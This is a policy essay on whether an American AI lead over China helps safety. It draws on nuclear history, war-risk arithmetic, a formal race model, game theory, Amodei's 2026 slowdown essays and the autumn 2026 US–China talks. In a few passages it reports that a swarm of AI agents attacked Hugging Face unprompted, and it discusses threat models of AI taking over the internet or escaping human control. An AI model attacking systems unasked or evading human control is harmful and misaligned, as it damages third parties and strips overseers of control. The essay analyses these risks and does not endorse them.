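Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear years are a single case, in which one shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how officials reasoned as well as the result. In that reasoning, the closest parallel to AI is uncertainty about the rival's progress. Washington misjudged the Soviet programme by almost four years because it relied on general beliefs about Soviet backwardness. Today's estimates of the Chinese lag in AI rest on much better evidence, since anyone can test the models, but that evidence covers only what Chinese labs choose to release.

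Leaks are a problem in both cases, and probably a worse one now. Soviet agents had to recruit physicists inside a secret government project, whereas distillation requires only a customer account, because private companies develop AI and sell it to the public. Truman controlled every atomic bomb in the world, but an American president who wanted to hold back the best AI would have to overrule companies that depend on selling it and take it away from hospitals and businesses that already use it.

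AI's civilian uses also give today's leader more to offer. In the 1940s nobody knew what nuclear energy was worth commercially, whereas AI already has customers around the world, so Amodei's proposed incentive, access to AI, is more valuable than anything Truman could promise. But these uses also make AI harder to control, since an inspector cannot easily tell a data centre used to design medicines from one used to design weapons.

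The American nuclear monopoly also had a clear end, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. AI has no equivalent moment. China already has models that do much of what American ones do, and its lag may be short in programming and long in something else. A leader could not be sure when its advantage had become decisive, or when it had ended. Extra warheads matter less once a country can reliably retaliate, but AI has no obvious point at which further capability stops mattering. Advocates can fairly say that this makes staying ahead more valuable than it was in 1949, but it also means that a follower might never feel safe enough to stop competing.

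Some differences favour a lead in AI more clearly. AI may speed up AI research, whereas atomic bombs did not help physicists invent better bombs. A lab can also copy a finished model in minutes if it has the chips to run it, while the Americans had to produce scarce uranium or plutonium for every weapon. In the podcast with Mallaby, Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, argues that no rival could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months by putting AI to use faster. The nuclear case gives reason to doubt this where the advantage depends on building hardware, since the United States took about three years to go from two bombs to fifty.

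The largest difference between that period and today weakens the advocates' case. The Soviet Union of 1945 could threaten western Europe with its army but could not destroy an American city, as China now can. Washington judged an attack too dangerous even when its rival had no bomb, and an AI lead would have to overcome a nuclear deterrent that Truman did not face during the monopoly.

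## Using the time: easing tensions, bargaining and safety work

Instead of building an arsenal, a government that leads in AI can try to keep the peace until relations with its rival improve, negotiate while it is ahead, and make its own systems safer.

### Why time might favour peace

The simplest hope is that the lead deters war while it lasts. Anthropic predicts that an overwhelming American advantage in AI would powerfully deter aggression. But a capability deters only a rival that knows about it, and the cyber tools that a leader could deploy soonest work best in secret. If the United States showed China which systems it could break into, Chinese engineers would start fixing the vulnerabilities. Deterrence also gives no reason to expect better relations afterwards, because disputes such as the one over Taiwan would remain when the lead ended.

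Tensions may ease when leaders change. The Soviet Union became somewhat easier to deal with after Stalin died in 1953, and much easier after Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985. But nobody could have known long in advance when either change would come, and a lead of a year or two leaves little time for one to happen. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012. The only change of leader with a set date is in the United States, where Trump's term ends in January 2029, and it may not help. When Trump and Xi met in November 2026, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quoted Trump as saying that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". If relations depend that much on two people, a government that waits for a better time to bargain could just as easily miss a good one.

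A government's interests can change before its leaders do. For example, a serious AI accident might frighten both governments into wanting limits. But that could happen whether or not the United States was ahead, so it is a weak reason to seek a lead.

Time could also help with inspection. Any agreement to limit AI needs a way to check that both sides obey, and the methods are immature. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that AI companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, much as regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to it, but thezvi writes that evaluators are getting less access than employees because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property. If American companies hesitate to open up to evaluators they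 have invited, they are a long way from admitting Chinese inspectors. A year or two of practice in the United States would help, although falling training costs will make secret projects easier to hide.

Finally, Beijing might accept terms from a much stronger rival that it would refuse from an equal. Such terms tend to last only as long as the weakness that produced them, unless they still suit China once it has caught up. Unlike a promise to stay a generation behind, a mutual promise to warn about AI accidents would probably still suit it.

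### The risk of war over twenty years

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a major war between the United States and China is 1 per cent a year. The chance of getting through 20 years without one is 0.99 to the power of 20, or 81.8 per cent, which leaves an 18.2 per cent chance of war. Now suppose that the United States gains a two-year lead, and that the yearly risk rises to 3 per cent while the lead lasts because Beijing is tempted to act before it is too late. The total then depends on what happens afterwards:

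| Yearly risk of war | Chance of war within 20 years |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent throughout | 18.2 per cent |
| 3 per cent for 2 years, then 0.5 per cent | 14.0 per cent |
| 3 per cent for 2 years, then 1 per cent | 21.5 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent for 2 years, then 1 per cent | 17.4 per cent |

The two dangerous years would reduce the overall risk of war if they led to a settlement that halved the yearly risk, but would increase it if relations went back to where they were. Any permanent fall to below about 0.78 per cent a year would be enough to make up for those two years. If the risk fell to 0.5 per cent and later returned to 1 per cent, it would have to stay at the lower level for a little over eight years, about four times the length of the lead, to break even.

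Advocates would dispute the 3 per cent figure because they expect a lead to deter China. In the last row of the table, the lead halves the risk for two years and then has no further effect. Even then, the total risk falls by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the benefit of waiting has to come after the lead ends.

A better reply is that the risk would rise above 1 per cent a year if the United States gave up its lead. Anthropic calls a neck-and-neck race with China destabilising. If such a race meant a risk of 2 per cent a year, the total over 20 years would be 33.2 per cent, and even the scenario in the third row would be much safer. But this reply works only if the lead prevents a close race altogether, and if China draws level after two years, the lead has only delayed one.

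### Bargaining now or later

Anthropic argues that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead in capabilities. The company gives no historical example, but the idea is reasonable. A country that is a year ahead can promise restraint without losing its lead, and it has things to trade, such as chips. Anthropic adds that in a close race, governments may be reluctant to regulate AI at all for fear of falling behind.

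The larger the American lead, the worse it would be for China if both countries agreed to stop where they are. If the length of tasks that AI systems can handle doubles every four months, a freeze during a six-month American lead would leave China with systems that handle tasks about a third as long as American ones can. With a 12-month lead, the figure would be an eighth. Washington could instead propose a common ceiling at the level its own systems have already reached. Beijing could accept that more easily because it could catch up, but the American lead would end once it did.

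Stalin faced a choice like this over the Baruch Plan and preferred to catch up. The first American–Soviet agreement to limit long-range missiles came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. This is only one rivalry, but it fits the view that the side that is behind will agree to limits once they no longer lock in its inferiority.

The language used about China may matter as well as the terms offered to it. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singapore newspaper, Falcucci grants that Amodei may be right about export controls. But he thinks it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate, and he would begin with what both countries stand to lose. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. As he acknowledges,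 this is evidence about voters, not about the leaders who would negotiate.

Waiting also leaves China outside the rules. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* makes this objection to Amodei's coalition. A biological weapon designed with a frontier model, or an AI system that escaped human control, would threaten people whatever side their government was on. If Chinese labs test their models as little as Anthropic claims, delaying an agreement with them by two years could leave time for the kind of accident it was meant to prevent.

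Some people would therefore seek an agreement first. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two governments would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American labs would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race, while the US government tried to slow China down.

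Lifland keeps the lead as insurance in case diplomacy fails, whereas Anthropic wants a larger lead before serious diplomacy begins. Lifland's plan uses up part of the lead before anyone knows how China will respond. Under Anthropic's plan, by the time the lead is large enough, China may have concluded that the United States wants superiority rather than safety.

### Amodei's September essay and its critics

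*We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published on 12 September 2026, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to bring in outside evaluators first. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

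Amodei thinks the extra time is worth much more now than it was in 2023, when campaigners first proposed a pause. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from them about dangerous AI, but they can learn a great deal from today's models. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a leader should save most of its extra time for when its systems are close to those levels, because safety researchers will then have the right kind of system to study.

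*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's essay as saying that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei therefore also wants measures to hold China back. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), which relays a report by the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes his prediction that these measures would widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, the period when he thinks AI will matter most to geopolitics.

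Chinese commentators objected that Amodei was asking China to cooperate while seeking to hold it back. The state-backed Global Times called his plan a "Cold War playbook", according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei was contradicting himself. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University attributed Amodei's position to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese models. China's foreign ministry called for an "open, inclusive" approach and an end to "fear-mongering and confrontation".

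A newspaper's anger is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would sign, and within two weeks the government had agreed to talks on AI. But Xiang identified a real problem with Amodei's position, which asks China to coordinate on safety with a country that is openly trying to extend its lead. Amodei could answer that the leading country has to protect itself until it has an agreement it can verify, but a Chinese official could use the same argument to justify China catching up before it coordinates.

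Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought it would help China. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites his argument that the United States is ahead and must stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with him. The objection is strong if AI has a finish line and the American lead is only half a year, since a country that stops for longer than its lead comes second. It is weaker against a slowdown shorter than the lead, which is the most Amodei proposed. And if Amodei is right that a capable and badly controlled swarm could do catastrophic damage, the first country to build one might gain nothing from being first.

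Industry leaders were more sympathetic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but does not want AI companies to regulate themselves. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public.

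### The talks of autumn 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in late September to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). On 10 November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

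The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency quoted Xi more generally about keeping AI under human control. Trump said he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

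The governments had not yet settled the details of the incident channel when the Shenzhen meeting took place, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. It is unclear whether the dialogue session that both sides had promised for November took place. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The United States and China reached these agreements when the American lead was roughly half a year, so they did not need a lead of 12 to 24 months to start talking. But none of the agreements limits what either country may build. An incident channel does not reduce either side's capabilities, and neither side can easily check whether a human takes part in the other's military decisions. Anthropic could still be right that Beijing would make larger concessions to a stronger America.

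The effort to lengthen the lead also complicated the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on renting advanced chips abroad. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. The meeting still went ahead, so Beijing was evidently willing to talk while Washington tightened its controls.

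Washington made allowances too, with Trump putting off tougher chip limits, according to reports cited in Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Asked about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he said you don't want to "insult China just before you get there". He also suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. If Beijing believes him, it has less reason to make concessions now for chips it could buy later.

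It is too early to know whether the improvement in relations will last. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip controls, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington could strain it. In the worked example, the governments would have to keep relations calm for many years, and by December they had done so for a few months.

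### Spending the lead on safety

A lead is like a budget of months. If American labs stop for three months to make their systems safer, Chinese labs are up to three months closer when they start again, and the armed forces have that much less time to field new weapons before China has the same AI. The table shows how much of a lead would be left after delays of different lengths, if every month of delay cost a full month of lead:

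| Lead at the start | After a six-week delay | After a six-month pause | After a one-year slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.6 months | 1 month | China ahead by 5 months |
| 12 months | 10.6 months | 6 months | none |
| 24 months | 22.6 months | 18 months | 12 months |

Aschenbrenner had the six-month pause in mind for a country with a two-year lead. The one-year slowdown is the lower end of what Amodei hopes for. The United States now leads by about seven months, so it could not slow down for a year alone without losing its lead. Even if it led by 12 months, the slowdown would leave no time to consolidate a military advantage.

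Amodei announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026), the company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continue, which should make up for some of the delay.

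A six-week delay is roughly an eighth of a 12-month lead, or a quarter of a six-month one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is comparing Anthropic with its American competitors, not measuring the country's lead over China. If OpenAI keeps training in the meantime, that lead may not shrink at all, and Anthropic only loses ground to OpenAI. The United States can use its lead for safety work only if all its leading labs slow down, which is one reason Amodei wants Congress to pass a law.

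Outsiders also have little way of checking the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the new one. The company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But if Americans have to take Anthropic's word for it, Beijing is unlikely to treat the delay as a sign of restraint.

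Slowing down may shorten the lead by less than the table assumes. ChinaTalk considers a case in which American labs hold back finished models for an extra six months of safety testing. Chinese labs gain perhaps six months by following American ones. The delay would leave them with six months' fewer models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. If each month of delay shortened the lead by only half a month, a seven-month lead could allow a 14-month slowdown. The armed forces also need not wait for a model's release, since a government could use a model that the public cannot. But Anthropic has delayed the training itself, so there is no finished model to use.

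In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a lead measured in months. As AI improves, that compute can provide more automated researchers and more AI workers for the economy and the military. The United States would still have the chips after a slowdown, so it might lose little or nothing by pacing. The risks he considers include China pooling its compute while American companies cannot, and export controls failing during the slowdown. His argument supports a delay of months better than one of many years, which would give Chinese chipmakers time to catch up.

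Lifland thinks researchers will need many years to learn with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, meaning how to make it reliably act as its developers intend. If he is right, no lead the United States could plausibly gain would be long enough, and an agreement with China would be necessary. Amodei estimates a year or two, which would fit within the longest lead Anthropic hopes for. Much of the disagreement about whether to bargain now therefore depends on how hard the safety problem is, which nobody knows.

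In the November essay Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One reason is that he wants to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, but he also cites AI's great benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If so, China is the main obstacle and an agreement with Beijing would be very valuable. Otherwise, he would oppose a pause even without a Chinese rival.

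Some safety work also protects the lead. Better security makes it harder for China to steal a model, and an AI that reliably follows orders is more useful to the military. Other precautions conflict with staying ahead. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Under that requirement, a lab that trained two such models a year would be unable to use its newest model in that research for four to six months of the year, though it could still use older ones.

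The leading country would lose more by such a wait as AI did more of the research. The speed limits Amodei now proposes are meant to keep AI's improvement of AI under control, but he once suggested that such self-improvement could make a temporary lead durable. If the United States adopted the limits alone, it would give up part of its best chance of pulling further ahead, and Chinese labs would not have to wait.

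## Whether a lead slows or speeds an arms race

Anthropic thinks that a wide American lead would make it easier for labs and governments to be careful, because they would feel less pressure to rush. Critics reply that trying to get such a lead is what makes China race. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay in the Cairo Review, Paul Triolo calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. He recalls that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's CEO, warned in 2017 that an AI race between the US and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

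Amodei and his critics could both be right, about different periods. The critics are describing the years the United States spends trying to get a lead, when the rush could speed up the arms race. Amodei could answer that a contest with a rival two years behind isn't much of a race, and a lead might slow the race once the United States has it.

### The security dilemma

A *security dilemma* arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. Both can end up worse off even if neither meant to attack. Washington restricts chip sales because it fears what the Chinese army would do with the chips. Beijing sees a rival trying to keep China weak, so it builds up its own chip industry and looks for ways to pressure the United States. American officials then take this as proof that they were right to worry. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of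 the AI Race* says a "snowball effect" of this kind is already under way.

The dilemma may be harder to escape with AI than it was with missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state can count its rival's planes but not its AI, and that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could each conclude from the evidence that they were falling behind. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a government that wrongly thought its rival was close might take risks it would otherwise avoid, and cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress. Underestimating a rival is also risky, and Washington made that mistake about Soviet progress toward an atomic bomb.

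### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of how much safety competing teams would give up to win. The model draws each team's capability at random between zero and some maximum. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

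A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the team's hostility towards the others. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly its payoff. If it doesn't try to win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. The follower has no reason to cut corners as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ. The safest level the leader can choose without tempting the follower to overtake is therefore:

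*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

This is the best formal support for the advocates. If hostility is 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.25 can maintain a safety level of only 0.25, which means a 75 per cent chance of disaster. Doubling the lead doubles the safety level, but so does halving hostility, and the derivation shows that only the follower's hostility matters. If the measures that widen the lead from 0.25 to 0.5 also raise the follower's hostility from 0.5 to 1, the leader is no safer than before.

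Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also give the overall chance of disaster. The figures below assume that capability varies between 0 and 1, so a team can close even the largest capability gap by taking no safety precautions.

| Teams and hostility | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
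| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams make a disaster more likely throughout the table, although the model has an exception when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Advocates of slowing China down can use this result, since doing so amounts to removing a competitor. But when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-best team, which is currently another American company. Holding China back by two years would not widen the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

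A lead over China might still help indirectly. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. According to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), he thinks the race between the superpowers largely explains why Washington doesn't regulate the companies. If so, a government that felt secure against China might be more willing to restrain its own companies. Ferguson concludes instead that an agreement with China has to come first. Trump treated the American lead as a reason to keep going in September, which favours Ferguson's view.

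In the model, teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because they can't tell when cutting corners would be worth the risk. If capability can vary twice as much as in the table, two fully hostile teams run no risk when neither knows any capabilities, a 33 per cent risk if each knows only its own, and a 42 per cent risk if each knows both. Between less hostile teams, open knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as the table shows. Inspections that make a treaty possible could therefore make bitter rivals more reckless if the treaty fell through. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes trust harder to build.

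The model can't settle the main dispute because it assigns capability at random and keeps hostility fixed. Critics expect China to spend more when it sees a rival pulling ahead, but the model doesn't allow teams to respond that way.

It also assumes that a team gains a lot by cutting corners, which may be wrong for some precautions. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that recent safety bills, which mostly require companies to test their models and disclose the results, would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training, and the next round of bills perhaps another 1 per cent. Together they would reduce an American advantage in compute from 10 to 1 to 9.8 to 1. At the Institute for Progress's rate of a little over three months per doubling, that would shorten the lead by about three days. Labs don't need a lead of 12 to 24 months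 to take these precautions, though they might need one for a six-month pause, the kind of safety work that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state would rather race alone than have both sides hold back. In a *stag hunt* it would rather both held back. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare. The table gives one state's payoffs, and its rival's are the mirror image:

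| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| You race, rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| You hold back, rival races | 0 | 0 |

The only difference is that the 3 and the 4 are swapped. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state races whatever its rival promises, while in the stag hunt it should do whatever it expects its rival to do. With these payoffs, holding back is better if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. At exactly two-thirds, holding back is worth 4 × ⅔ on average and racing is worth 3 × ⅔ + 2 × ⅓, both about 2.67.

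In a stag hunt, then, talk of a race can cause one. If Beijing thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that Washington will hold back, it should hold back too. If a few speeches about winning lower that estimate to 60 per cent, it should race, even though the technology hasn't changed. One government can also cause a race by itself. If Washington believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will race whatever it expects Beijing to do, and a Chinese government that would have preferred mutual restraint then does better by racing as well.

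Whether the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on what each would gain by reaching superintelligence alone. Someone who expects the winner to get a decisive advantage and keep control of its AI will see a prisoner's dilemma. A greater risk of losing control makes racing alone less attractive and moves the payoffs towards a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs are on the border between the games, with racing alone and mutual restraint valued equally, so a small disagreement about the benefit of winning or the risk of losing control is enough to change the advice.

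### Three risks of racing

Rendall and colleagues published their paper on the "triple risk" in October 2026. The three risks are that the United States loses the race it has started, that the race leads to war, and that people lose control of AI altogether. They consider the first two familiar from earlier arms races and the third new.

The paper's reasoning about the third risk begins with the claim that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. A race therefore leaves less time for safety research and draws money and people away from it. It also makes governments more secretive, which limits public debate and cooperation between American and Chinese researchers. Even careful developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries,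 several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

Rendall and colleagues show how officials might accept such a danger by quoting Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this is hostility of 1 or more. Their model leaves out levels above 1, at which a team prefers disaster to its rival's success.

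Aschenbrenner argued that the danger of uncontrolled AI was a reason to get ahead, since a leader could use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that his plan depends on several assumptions. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either give in to American pressure or lose a conflict with losses Washington could accept. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. This last objection is hard to answer because even a long lead would not make an unwilling government cautious.

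The first risk, that the United States might lose a race, is a reason to avoid one only if there would otherwise be no race. If China is going to pursue superintelligence anyway, holding back makes an American defeat more likely. Much of the paper's case therefore rests on its claim that China isn't yet racing. The paper's evidence is that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the early nuclear programmes and that China, at least in public, isn't talking or acting as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

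The paper's proposal that countries share what they learn about AI safety would make sense even if China were racing, because no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to set off a nuclear weapon without authorization. A country could similarly share AI safety methods while keeping its lead in capability, although some methods that make AI obey its developers would also make it more useful to an army.

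### What China is trying to build

Beijing's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology to improve factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and are not aiming for AGI. Chinese firms concentrate on making models cheaper to run, getting them adopted and building them into machines. Robots and other physical uses of AI are a main target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* describes the government's "AI Plus" programme as a ten-year plan to spread AI across the economy by 2035. That timetable is slow by the standards of people who expect superintelligence before 2030.

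The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) reaches the same conclusion as Chan. Astral Codex Ten does too, partly because China's leaders seem too calm to believe that a rival with superintelligence could dominate them. The blog, relying mostly on private conversations, says they expect to need about ten years to catch up in chips and accept being a year or two behind in models until then.

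Other analysts disagree. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, calls AGI a top-priority project in the Communist Party's technology planning. He points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city government and the science ministry. *Wuhan’s AI Development*, from the Washington research centre CSET, also describes AGI as a goal the national government shares with DeepSeek and other companies. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan, which runs to 2030, the first important national policy document to mention AGI.

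A research institute and a mention in a plan show that Beijing is interested in AGI, but not that it is running a crash programme. Spending would normally be better evidence, but it is hard to interpret here because Chinese companies can't buy the best chips and have far less capital. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American data-centre companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. The gap may well reflect China's limited access to chips and capital rather than a lack of interest in AGI.

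Beijing's refusal of the American chips that Washington had approved for sale is more revealing. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and expected it to decide the balance of power, would probably have taken all the chips it could get. China's leaders seem to be preparing for a long competition. That supports Rendall and colleagues for now, but it is little evidence of what those leaders would do if they became convinced that the United States was about to win.

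### How China responded to the controls

China's chip policy is the clearest example of the security dilemma. China had wanted a strong chip industry for decades, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading in every major part of the industry by 2030. According to Chan, two rounds of American action then made self-sufficiency a priority for the whole government. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from its chipmaker in Taiwan and kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The Biden administration's controls of October 2022 and 2023 restricted advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. Chan says this sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese state, and he compares the resulting effort to the Manhattan Project. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls. DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that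 it is the first five-year plan since the controls took effect.

Beijing thus responded to chip controls with a push for chips, but for several years it made no comparable push for AGI. It is harder to tell whether American talk of a race has changed China's aims. Amadori and colleagues cite the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment and a report that Chinese authorities told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. AGI then appeared in the five-year plan in March 2026. All of this fits the critics' account, but it fits equally well if the government took the subject more seriously because AI had improved and DeepSeek had succeeded, and would have done so whatever Americans said.

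Some people argue that Washington should keep its lead modest, because a wide gap might push Beijing to raise chip independence from roughly its fifth national priority to its first, and so catch up sooner. Astral Codex Ten calls it odd to keep a lead small now so that it can be bigger later, and adds that anyone who believes this can't also oppose safety rules on the grounds that they might shrink the lead. The first objection isn't decisive, since a moderate lead that lasts could be worth more than a wide one that frightens China into a crash programme. By Chan's account, though, chips have been a top priority since 2022, so Beijing may have little restraint left to preserve.

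### Who promoted the race story

Americans first had reason to talk of an AI race in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, describes how American companies then used the idea to argue against regulation. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* likewise finds that people with industry motives have mainly used the idea of an arms race to resist regulation.

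The military suppliers Palantir and Scale AI cited China as a reason for the Pentagon to spend more on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. During these years Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Rendall and colleagues quote a warning about "Better dead than Red" from three men, including Wang and Eric Schmidt. Schmidt chaired the national commission that in 2021 called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

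The idea also took hold among government officials, who had no AI products to sell. Transformer traces the Biden administration's controls partly to a network of researchers and foundations who worried about AGI and believed that whoever reached it first would gain a lasting advantage. One of those foundations is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Axios later reported that Biden's senior officials privately judged every move by whether it would keep China from winning.

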